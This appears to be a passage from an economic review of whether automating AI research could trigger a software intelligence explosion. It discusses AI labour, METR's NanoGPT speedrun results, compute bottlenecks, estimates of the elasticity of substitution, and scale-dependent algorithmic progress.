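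In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic put the gain in overall pace "well short of" a doubling. It estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed, while Greenblatt's formula requires a gain of only about 5.3. Anthropic has not published the method behind its estimate.

None of these figures shows whether acceleration can sustain itself, because that depends on how much acceleration each further gain in capability adds. The rise in Anthropic's self-reports from 2 to 4 within a few weeks bears on this, but the measurements are so loose that the rise could partly reflect a change in mood or in how people understood the question.

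### Buying AI labour

A company can add AI researchers by spending more inference compute, and it can make each one better by using a more capable model. Cunningham and colleagues combine quantity and quality in one expression:

AI labour = K × C^γ

K is inference compute and C is capability. The exponent γ (gamma) measures how much capability counts relative to the amount of compute. Older estimates of how inference compute can make up for a weaker model imply a γ of 0.15 to 0.3, if C is e raised to the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. One more point on the index is then equivalent to 16 to 35 per cent more inference compute.

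If a company divides its budget efficiently, the elasticity of research effort with respect to capability, ε(R,C), equals γ times the share of research spending that goes on inference, or running AI researchers. If that share is 10 per cent, a model one point better would increase research effort by only 1.5 to 3 per cent. If it is 50 per cent, the increase would be 7.5 to 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on this share for any company.

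The use of AI labour in research seems to be rising quickly. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become far more valuable in research. OpenAI did not give the level, though the starting share must have been 1 per cent or less for a 100-fold rise to be possible. A rise from 0.01 to 1 per cent would leave AI labour a minor input, while a rise from 0.5 to 50 per cent would make it one of the largest.

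Heavy use of AI also doesn't show that the extra work is worth much, because more AI labour adds little once there is already plenty for the range of tasks AI can do.

### What agents achieve without people

One way to measure the value of AI labour is to give AI agents and people the same budget and compare the improvements they achieve. METR (2026) defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the two achieve equal improvement. The agent is better value than a person only on budgets below this horizon.

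METR measured this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants took 82 steps to cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two. The contest resembles work on large models in some ways. Muon, a training method that a contestant invented for it, cut the training time by 21 per cent, and developers have since used it in much larger models.

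To estimate the cost of human work, METR interviewed two leading contestants about six of their improvements. It also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every improvement in the contest, then checked and corrected those estimates against the interviews. It settled on 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of the hours had gone into ideas that failed, and one contestant told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

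The cost of each 1 per cent gain in training speed stayed about the same while the speed roughly doubled. This would put β in Jones's equation, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, near zero over that range. METR doubts this would hold over a wider range.

METR then had six AI models try to beat the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of experiments on 32 chips. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found nothing that held up when METR repeated the measurements, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a final improvement of about 1.5 per cent, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1 per cent. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would have bought an improvement of about 4 per cent.

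The contest's maintainer judged that about 70 per cent of the two best models' ideas were good enough to adopt. He praised a faster way of loading data that GPT-5.5 had found, but called most of the changes "fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 had tried about 650 variants, most of them small adjustments to the same few settings. Some other changes, such as freezing part of the model just before the finish, worked only because they fitted the contest's exact target.

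Anthropic's tests gave very different results. Mythos Preview made a small training program about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Much of the difference is probably because Anthropic's program started with a lot of room for improvement, while contestants had been refining NanoGPT for almost two years.

The dollar figures are rough. The horizon of Opus 4.8 falls from $3,300 to $120 if 1 per cent costs $1,000 of human work, and rises to $14,400 if it costs $10,000. The agents also ran many wasteful experiments, which made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a more efficient set-up would have saved money without finding much more speed. The test leaves out people working with AI, which is how most laboratories use it.

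METR's results also predate several stronger models. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) lists Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 as models METR did not test. Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar games, where Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5 per cent. That is a large gain in exploring without instructions, which the agents in the speedrun did poorly. The gain may not carry over to training algorithms, however. In its system card for Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, Anthropic still rated the model "well below the capability level of our human engineers" on automated AI research.

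### Low-hanging fruit

Even if $3,300 spent on an agent buys as much improvement as the same money spent on a person, running the agent twice doesn't double the improvement. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains why by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree. A person picks slowly but can reach every apple, while a robot picks quickly but reaches only the low branches. Once one robot has picked those, a second robot of the same height has nothing left to pick.

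Let h be the share of improvements within the agent's reach. X is spending on people and Z is spending on agents, and r₁ and r₂ are the rates at which each finds the improvements it can reach. Then:

share of improvements left = h × e^(−r₁X − r₂Z) + (1 − h) × e^(−r₁X)

Suppose an agent working alone can find at most 40 per cent of the possible improvements, however much the company spends, but finds them four times as fast per dollar as a person does. On a budget that would let a person find 22 per cent of all the improvements, the agent finds 25 per cent. On four times that budget, the person finds 63 per cent and the agent 39 per cent.

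The company does best by spending on agents first, then switching to people when the next dollar buys the same improvement from either. Each new model then brings a one-time jump in efficiency, after which people continue to improve efficiency at the old proportional rate. With the bottleneck in the CES function, hiring more people would make extra AI labour useful again, but here only an agent with a longer reach can find the remaining improvements without human help.

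A series of such jumps could still lead to self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and Shetty state the condition in terms of METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. If doubling one generation's time horizon lets it more than double the next generation's, progress speeds up without human help. Whether this happens depends on how many improvements are just beyond what present models can do.

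METR's results fit this model only in part. The two older AI models stopped improving early, as it predicts. The newer ones gained roughly the same amount from each doubling of their spending, well into the thousands of dollars. These returns diminish steeply but don't show a fixed ceiling. The starting record also included some changes made by AI, so other agents may already have found some of the easy improvements. The model also leaves out that AI can make people faster, and that a human discovery can open up new easy improvements for agents.

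### How many researchers can work at once

If AI could do everything a human researcher does, a company could run millions of copies. The copies would speed up research only to the extent that they found different useful things to do, since two teams that discover the same algorithm produce only one new algorithm.

In Jones's equation, the exponent λ allows for duplicated work, but doubling research effort multiplies progress by the same factor however large the effort already is. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to design, build and test improvements in several rounds.

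Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on the research effort a field can absorb at any one time. The ceiling depends on what he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. Examples include simulators that let engineers test many designs at once and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Useful research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the ceiling.

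Growth after full automation depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the available research effort, the ceiling makes no difference. If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology itself improves, growth still explodes, but later. If it rises just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but cannot keep raising it.

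Jones's equation can illustrate all three cases, with λ and β both equal to 1. Suppose each 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency adds 2 per cent to research effort, because AI researchers become both cheaper to run and cleverer. Without a ceiling, the growth rate of efficiency doubles every time efficiency doubles. If the ceiling limits the increase in useful effort to 1.5 per cent, the growth rate rises by a factor of only 1.4 with each doubling. If it limits the increase to 1 per cent, the growth rate stays constant.

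This weakens the common practice of predicting an intelligence explosion from the return to research. A return below one still rules out an explosion in the simplest loop, with a fixed stock of chips, but a return above one is no longer enough to predict an explosion. Most past growth happened when researchers were scarce, so we can infer little from it about a ceiling that research had not yet reached.

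AI teams may be able to grow much larger than human teams before adding researchers stops helping. New copies of a model can start with everything the existing copies know, without years of training, and they can share code and experiment logs. They presumably won't leave to found a competitor. Trammell expects the switch from human to AI researchers to cause a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together.

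At present, copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the value of having many. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers will eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, because models are far easier to alter than brains.

Nobody has measured how many agents can work on an AI research problem before they begin to repeat one another's work. Trammell proposes testing this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed time. Better coordination would raise that number, but it would not shorten each experiment, because some calculations must wait for earlier ones to finish. More chips allow a laboratory to run more experiments at once, but finishing any single experiment sooner takes faster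 chips or better methods.

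## Compute for experiments

Researchers usually can't work out on paper whether a new training method will help. They have to train one model with the method and one without it, then compare the two. Some methods help small models but not large ones, so researchers repeat the test at larger sizes. If AI supplied unlimited ideas and code while a company's stock of chips stayed the same, most of the ideas would have to wait to be tested.

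### What laboratories spend on experiments

OpenAI spends only a small part of its research and development compute on final training runs. Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
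|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Denain and Wu estimated the cost of most final runs from the number of calculations, the rental price of chips and how much of the chips' capacity each run used. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, it falls to about 12 per cent.

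The remaining 77 to 90 per cent of spending is an upper limit for experiments, because it also covers synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Experiments make up a smaller share of computation than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final training run.

OpenAI's spending categories don't show how much it spends on compute for experiments. Press reports said it spent $3 billion on "training" compute in 2024, and Epoch AI estimated that it spent another $2 billion on "research" compute. Epoch AI combined the two because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates them. The final training runs of released models cost only about $500 million, so most of the "training" money must have paid for something else.

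### What laboratories buy as compute gets cheaper

How much a fixed stock of chips would limit research depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between experimental compute and researchers' labour. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

They start from an AI that can replace any human researcher and a stock of chips that doesn't grow. In the notation of Jones's equation, with s for the weight of experimental compute, algorithms then improve explosively under these conditions:

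| σ | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β |
| Exactly 1 | λ × (1 − s) > β |
| Below 1 | β < 0 |

If σ is below one, research effort reaches a ceiling, so growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. If they did, a constant human workforce could have produced an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

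They infer σ from what laboratories buy. A laboratory that keeps its costs down will adjust its mix of compute (E) and labour (L) to their prices, according to this equation:

ln(E ÷ L) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

Suppose the price of compute halves and wages stay the same. If σ is zero, each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, so the laboratory buys no more per researcher and spends a smaller share of its budget on it. If σ is one, compute per researcher doubles and the share stays the same. If σ is two, compute per researcher quadruples and the share rises.

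Whitfill and Wu had 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. They took wages from the accounts of DeepMind and OpenAI where they could, and otherwise from sources such as job adverts and salary websites. They used chip rental rates for the price of compute. They had no yearly data on experimental compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024.

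Their baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which rises to 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and compute per employee rose proportionally more. On this estimate, enough AI labour could make up for a shortage of chips, and research effort could grow without limit.

### The rising price of a large experiment

Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers have to test ideas at close to the size of the largest models. Under this assumption, each experiment needs more compute as those models grow. The input that matters is the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run, which depends on experimental compute divided by training compute (E ÷ T).

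With this input, the estimate of σ falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for errors in the data. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, research needs researchers and large experiments in fixed proportions, so extra AI labour adds nothing without more experiments.

The answer reverses because near-frontier experiments got more expensive relative to wages over the decade, even though compute got cheaper. If the price of a calculation halves while the largest training run grows ten-fold, an experiment at that size costs five times as much. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. If the relevant price were falling, that would suggest that compute can replace other inputs, but because the price rose, it suggests that other inputs cannot replace compute.

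Whitfill and Wu do not settle which version is right. The baseline uses better data, but adding training compute to the equation changed the estimate of σ, which should not have happened if the baseline were correct.

Calculating compute prices a different way weakens Whitfill and Wu's baseline result further, lowering the estimate to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They describe this as qualitatively similar, but it is below one, unlike the baseline estimate. With equal weights on the two inputs, a σ of 0.89 caps research effort at a few hundred times its present level. When they use only the years from 2020, the baseline method gives 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so these years can't rule out a value below one either.

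The estimate for near-frontier experiments has a different weakness. It assumes that experimental compute is always a third of training compute, so the number of such experiments never changes. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be "badly wrong" if the real ratio moved a lot. The assumed level is almost certainly wrong. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development compute in 2024 as on its final training runs. An error of the same size every year would not affect σ, but a drift in the ratio over ten years would.

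Both versions also assume that laboratories could freely choose the cheapest mix of inputs. A company that doubles its staff every year may not be able to hire as many researchers as it wants, and a large buyer of chips may get a discount that rental prices don't reflect. Better algorithms also make an experiment cheaper even if chip prices stay the same. If algorithms improved about as fast as chip prices fell, accounting for this would bring the baseline estimate closer to one, though not below it.

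Which of the two results to accept therefore depends mainly on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. A later review, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), calls the evidence mixed for this reason. Experiments may have to grow because, according to Josephson in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the algorithms that help large models most also take the most compute to find and validate.

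### The argument from factories

Before Whitfill and Wu's estimates, the debate relied on evidence from other industries. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett argue that research needs both thought and experimental data, and that neither can fully replace the other. They point out that, of the software fields they compare, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each three- to four-fold a year.

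They gauge the strength of the bottleneck using data from American manufacturing, where a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. If AI research were similar, they say, an acceleration driven by software alone would end before efficiency had risen tenfold.

They don't show the calculation, but a simple version gives a similar result. Suppose AI does all the thinking, its labour grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, and labour and compute start with equal weight. If the return to research is 3, progress accelerates for as long as 1 per cent more AI labour adds at least a third of a per cent to research effort. The acceleration ends once algorithms are five times as efficient as at the start if σ is 0.7, or 512 times as efficient if σ is 0.9. If the return is below 2, progress never accelerates with either value of σ.

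Erdil and Barnett add that programmers have automated much of their own work for decades without a dramatic acceleration in science. They call all this evidence low-quality and don't rule out a σ of one or more in AI research. But they think an explosion from software alone should be considered unlikely until someone produces better evidence.

Tom Davidson, one of the economists behind the automation model discussed earlier, replied in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research group Forethought. He disputes three steps in the argument.

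The first is the use of factory data. In these data the ratio of labour to capital often varied only about two-fold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Most of the estimates also measure changes over only a few years. Over longer periods firms reorganise production around whatever they have most of, which brings σ closer to one, and fast AI researchers might do this in days or weeks. Factory data also show the effect of having more workers, but not of having cleverer ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best.

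Davidson also argues that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments matter, and that their number stays fixed. Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute, yet algorithms kept improving at the same pace. This is strong evidence against a σ near zero, unless the larger training runs themselves caused much of the measured improvement.

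Finally, Davidson objects to the low ceiling on the speed-up that some values of σ imply. He says published estimates for the wider economy put σ at roughly 0.45 to 0.87. With equal weights, an unlimited supply of perfect researchers would then speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of between 2 and 100, and by only about five at a σ of 0.7. Davidson finds anything below 10 implausible, because such researchers could run smaller tests, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the software. They could also move to work that needs few large experiments, such as building better tools around a trained model. He bases this objection on judgement rather than measurement, and accepts that a sceptic could simply believe in a low ceiling.

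He concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1. The difference between these values has little effect at first but a large one once AI labour has grown enough. If AI labour grows 1,000-fold on fixed chips, research effort rises about 10-fold at a σ of 0.83 and 32-fold at a σ of 1. If AI labour grows 100,000-fold, research effort rises about 20-fold and 316-fold respectively.

Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40 per cent, and calls the numbers very tentative. He defines an explosion as software improvements equivalent to using at least 100,000 times as much training compute, achieved in less than a year and without more hardware. A smaller or slower acceleration would not count, so the chance that progress speeds up for a while could be much higher.

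### Running the curve backwards

A production function that can forecast the next 1,000-fold change should also fit the last one. Since 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by very roughly a factor of 100 million, while research labour has grown perhaps 1,000-fold, so compute per researcher was about 100,000 times lower in 2012.

If σ is 0.7 and researchers and compute have equal weight today, the CES function implies, absurdly, that doubling the number of AI researchers in the world in 2012 would have sped up progress by only half a per cent. If the inputs had equal weight in 2012 instead, extra compute would be almost worthless today, yet OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute in 2024. A σ below one also implies that laboratories should spend a smaller share of their budgets on compute as it gets cheaper, but that share has risen.

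This is a serious objection to a low σ between labour and raw compute. A defender of a low σ can avoid it by counting near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. The number of such experiments has changed far less than the amount of compute, so neither input would have become extremely scarce. Laboratories would also have had to buy much more compute each year just to run the same number of large experiments.

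Most people would expect a laboratory with OpenAI's chips but far fewer researchers, each thinking far more slowly, to progress much more slowly than OpenAI does. If they are right, the escape implies an odd coincidence, that extra labour stops helping at just about the level today's laboratories have reached. A defender could reply that chips would sit unused in the slow laboratory, whereas real researchers keep asking for more of them. Those requests show that experiments limit progress today, but they don't show how much faster researchers could go with better-designed experiments.

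### Getting more from each experiment

The CES function describes how inputs combine at one moment. It doesn't include the effect of today's discoveries on how much a laboratory can learn from the same chips next year. A different model adds that effect to Jones's equation:

growth rate of A = constant × (A^a × E)^(λs) × (A^b × K)^(λ(1−s)) × A^(−β)

Experimental compute (E) and the inference compute that runs AI researchers (K) are both fixed. The exponent b is the percentage by which AI labour grows when algorithms improve by 1 per cent. The exponent a is the percentage by which the value of the experiments grows. Experiments become more valuable when each one needs less compute, and also when AI has better judgement about which test to run, when to stop it and what a small test implies for a large model. Progress accelerates if:

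λ × [s × a + (1 − s) × b] > β

Suppose λ is 1, β is 0.5, b is 1 and experimental compute has two-thirds of the weight. If experiments never become more informative (a = 0), the left side is 0.33 and progress slows. If a is 0.6, the left side is 0.73 and progress accelerates even with the same chips.

This equation has a σ of one. With a σ below one, the slower-growing input eventually determines the rate of progress, and the condition becomes λ × (the smaller of a and b) > β. In the example, the left side is 0.6 and the right side is 0.5, so progress still accelerates. A low σ therefore doesn't rule out an explosion with a fixed supply of chips, as long as better algorithms relieve the shortage of experiments quickly enough.

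The next dispute is about the size of a. In Whitfill and Wu's version with near-frontier experiments, a is zero because better algorithms raise the power of the largest training run and of the experiments in the same proportion. A company could avoid this problem for a time by holding its models' capability steady and training them with less and less compute. Whitfill and Wu also assume that AI is no better than people at extrapolating from small tests.

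There is some evidence that small experiments can help predict how much larger models will behave. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, gives the example of GPT-4, some of whose properties OpenAI predicted from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But predicting how one design will perform as it grows is easier than predicting which of two new designs will be better at full size.

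### The return to research on fixed chips

Ho and Whitfill estimated the return to research (λ ÷ β) in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). In one method, they used the number of published papers to measure research effort in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, but the margins of error were wide and included values below one.

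Ho and Whitfill also estimated the return using OpenAI's growth after November 2022. Each year, its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models roughly tripled. They put compute's share of research spending at 59 to 75 per cent and used the midpoint, about two-thirds, as its weight. These figures give a return of about 0.96.

An estimate above one would be enough for acceleration if research needed only AI labour. If compute has two-thirds of the weight and doesn't grow, AI labour contributes only the other third. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide their estimates by three, which puts all of them below one. Dividing by three assumes a σ of one, and a lower σ would make the compute bottleneck worse.

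Their inputs could be wrong in either direction. OpenAI also uses ideas from universities, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly, so a measure of research effort that included universities would give a higher return. Measures of software progress are even less certain. Ho later guessed, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about ten-fold a year, with a range of 2- to 50-fold. At ten-fold, the OpenAI method gives a return of 2, or 0.67 after dividing by three. Software would have to improve more than 30-fold a year to bring the second figure above one.

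The weight on compute matters just as much, and a budget share is only one way to estimate it. Researchers interviewed for the forecast *AI 2027* guessed that they would progress 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of the compute. If they are right, ten times as many researchers sharing the same chips would together progress six times as fast, which gives labour a weight of 0.78. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, reports the researchers' guess but uses a weight of one half in its own model.

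| Weight of AI labour | Basis | Result if the return is 1.2 | Result if the return is 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | Budget shares (Ho and Whitfill) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | Davidson and Houlden's model | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 0.78 | Researchers' guess about a tenth of the compute | 0.9 | 1.5 |

If AI labour grows only in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, a result above one means that progress accelerates on fixed chips. AI labour would grow faster if AI researchers also became cleverer. Eth and Davidson account for this and for improvements made after the main training run, and estimate a return of about 1 to 4. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 because the chips are fixed. Part of the reduction is because each larger generation of hardware used to give researchers new, easy improvements that only worked at that size, and fixed chips would not.

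### A simulated explosion

Davidson and Houlden simulated what would happen after AI takes over all AI research while the stock of chips stays fixed. They suppose that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, all of them as capable as that person and thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. They ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn from these ranges:

| Input | Range | Median |
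|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Return to research, adjusted for fixed chips | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Total improvement possible before software reaches its limit | 10^6 to 10^16 times | 10^11 times |
| Elasticity of the pace of progress with respect to AI labour | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |

The return to research falls steadily as software approaches its limit, so every simulated explosion eventually ends. Davidson and Houlden measure the outcome in years of AI progress at the recent pace. They attribute half of that progress to software, so three years of AI progress takes six years' worth of software improvements.

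| Amount of progress | Chance that it happens within one year | Chance that it happens within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

With the median inputs, very little of this speed comes from the feedback loop. The immediate speed-up cuts the initial doubling time for software from three months to 11 days. Each doubling then takes only about 3 per cent less time than the one before. After about six doublings, the return to research falls below one and progress begins to slow.

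The result therefore depends heavily on how much research effort rises when labour grows 900-fold but compute stays fixed. Davidson and Houlden assume a σ of one. With equal weights on labour and compute, research effort then rises 30-fold, and allowing for duplicated work (λ = 0.6) gives a speed-up of about 8, which matches their median. With a σ of 0.7, research effort would rise only 4.5-fold and the speed-up would be about 2.5, near the bottom of their range. They also drew on surveys of researchers, who expected larger gains, but one of the surveys had only five respondents.

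Their median return of 1.2 is also sensitive to how they treat compute. They began with an estimate of 1.4 from computer vision and raised it to 4 because software also makes AI cleverer. They lowered it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and further adjustments brought it to 1.2. If they had instead halved the 4, to match the weight of one half they give compute elsewhere, the final return would have been about 0.8. Progress would then slow from the start, though from a much faster pace than today's. They justify the smaller cut by arguing that large experiments matter most and their number wasn't growing anyway.

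Assuming a fixed supply of chips is deliberately cautious. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. A growing supply of chips would weaken the bottleneck unless the compute needed for experiments grew just as fast.

### Measuring the bottleneck directly

The effect of compute is hard to isolate in data on past spending because other things changed over the same years. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing the improvements they find. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials to measure σ.

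Cutting compute would be a cheap way to run such a trial. With equal weights on staff and compute, a team that keeps its staff but loses nine-tenths of its compute would retain 18 per cent of its research effort if σ is 0.5, 24 per cent if it is 0.7, 32 per cent if it is one and 46 per cent if it is 2.58. The researchers who expected to work 40 per cent more slowly were in effect predicting that they would retain 60 per cent, which is higher than any of these figures. Either compute has less than half the weight or they underestimated how much they rely on it.

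A single cut in compute would not be enough to distinguish a low σ from a high weight on compute, because either would make the loss larger. The trial would need several compute budgets, and ideally several levels of AI labour at each. If having ten times as many AI agents helps a team with plenty of compute much more than a team with little, the two inputs are complements. The trial would also have to last long enough for teams to adapt, since researchers who lose most of their chips may take months to learn to work with smaller experiments.

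Ho and Whitfill also suggest testing how often an algorithm that performs best in small training runs also performs best in large ones. This test bears most directly on the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, because small experiments can replace large ones only if their results carry over. It is also the hardest to carry out, because it requires a full-size training run, which few organisations can afford.

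## Compute for training

A method that does well in experiments improves a released model only when developers use it in a training run. With a fixed number of chips, they can't make that run much larger, so capabilities keep rising only if better algorithms can substitute for extra training compute.

Most models of AI progress assume that they can. These models multiply algorithmic efficiency (A) by training compute (T), and capability depends only on the product, which researchers call effective compute:

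C = F(A × T)

F is any function that rises with effective compute. Doubling A has the same effect on F as doubling T, so ten doublings of A have the same effect as making the training run about 1,000 times as large. The formula sets no limit on how many times A can double.

The assumption also makes ε(C,A), one of the three terms in the condition for acceleration, easy to estimate. Under the assumption, it equals ε(C,T), which researchers can measure by training models of different sizes with the same algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues note that this equality can fail if a better algorithm saves a larger share of the compute in a large run than in a small one.

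### Algorithms that work better at scale

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used data on hundreds of past models to estimate that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Its main statistical model left out changes in how steeply performance improves with scale, because the data suggested they were negligible.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce that gain by experiment. They took a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with its older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. The components included the optimiser, which adjusts the model's internal numbers during training, and the method for tracking word order. Most of the replacements changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

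The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates gives a 21.7-fold improvement in efficiency over the designs of the early 2010s, but the modern model was only 7.9 times as efficient as those designs. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to testing a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in a Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

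Other researchers' estimates were then added for better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each piece of text. This brought the total to about 76-fold, which is 290 times too small.

The researchers found most of the missing gain when they varied the amount of compute. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design it began replacing in 2017. To match the accuracy the Transformer reached with about 10^15 calculations, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. When the Transformer used about 30 times as many calculations, the LSTM needed 29 times the Transformer's compute to match it. The table shows the gains when they extend these trends to about 10^22 calculations, typical of a large training run in 2023.

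| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to early Transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times |
| Improvements that don't depend on scale | 2.6 times |
| All together | 3,360 times |

The second row comes from correcting how developers split extra compute between larger models and more data. Influential advice from 2020 was to put most of it into model size, but a 2022 study showed that size and data should grow equally. Following the earlier advice wasted little compute in small training runs, but the waste grew with the size of the run. Measured in doublings, the first two rows account for 88 per cent of the total gain.

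Cunningham and colleagues summarise these findings as a yearly gain of 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. The frontier figure matches the older estimate of a 22,000-fold total gain. A revised version of the study gives a total of 3,360-fold, which works out to 2.1-fold a year.

Some of this measured progress needs no new algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, gives a hypothetical in which the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times as large at 2025's scale as at 2018's. If developers had switched to Transformers in 2018 and then only made their training runs larger, the usual method would still show a ten-fold algorithmic improvement over those seven years.

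If algorithms that seem to improve 2.5-fold a year would improve only 1.5-fold on fixed compute, the return to research falls by more than half, for example from 1.2 to about 0.5.

The size of the effect is very uncertain. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 calculations, so the 2023 figures extend the trend by about five orders of magnitude, as Ho points out in Epoch AI's newsletter. If the difference between the two slopes were a quarter smaller or larger, the total gain could be as low as 485-fold or as high as 35,860-fold. Gundlach and colleagues may also have underestimated how much of the gain depends on scale. They count mixture-of-experts designs as a constant two-fold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later studies in which the gain grows with compute. It is 7-fold at 10^22 calculations in one study and 20-fold at only 10^20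 in the other.

### An extreme case

Cunningham and colleagues show what scale-dependence could do to the feedback loop with a deliberately extreme formula:

C = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms have their full effect on capability until A reaches T, and after that they add nothing. The table compares this with the usual assumption in its simplest form, C = A × T.

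| A | T | C = A × T | C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 | 40,000 |

Once A passes 100, ε(C,A) drops from one to zero, and the core feedback loop stops. AI researchers could go on inventing better algorithms, but the models would get no better. In the last row, more chips double training compute, and capability quadruples because the company can now use algorithms it already had.

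Algorithmic progress seems to slow when training compute is fixed, but not to stop. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, Forethought calculates that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months at the growing compute frontier and about every 13 months when compute was fixed at 10^18 calculations. Nearly all of the progress at fixed compute came from one change, the switch to the Transformer.

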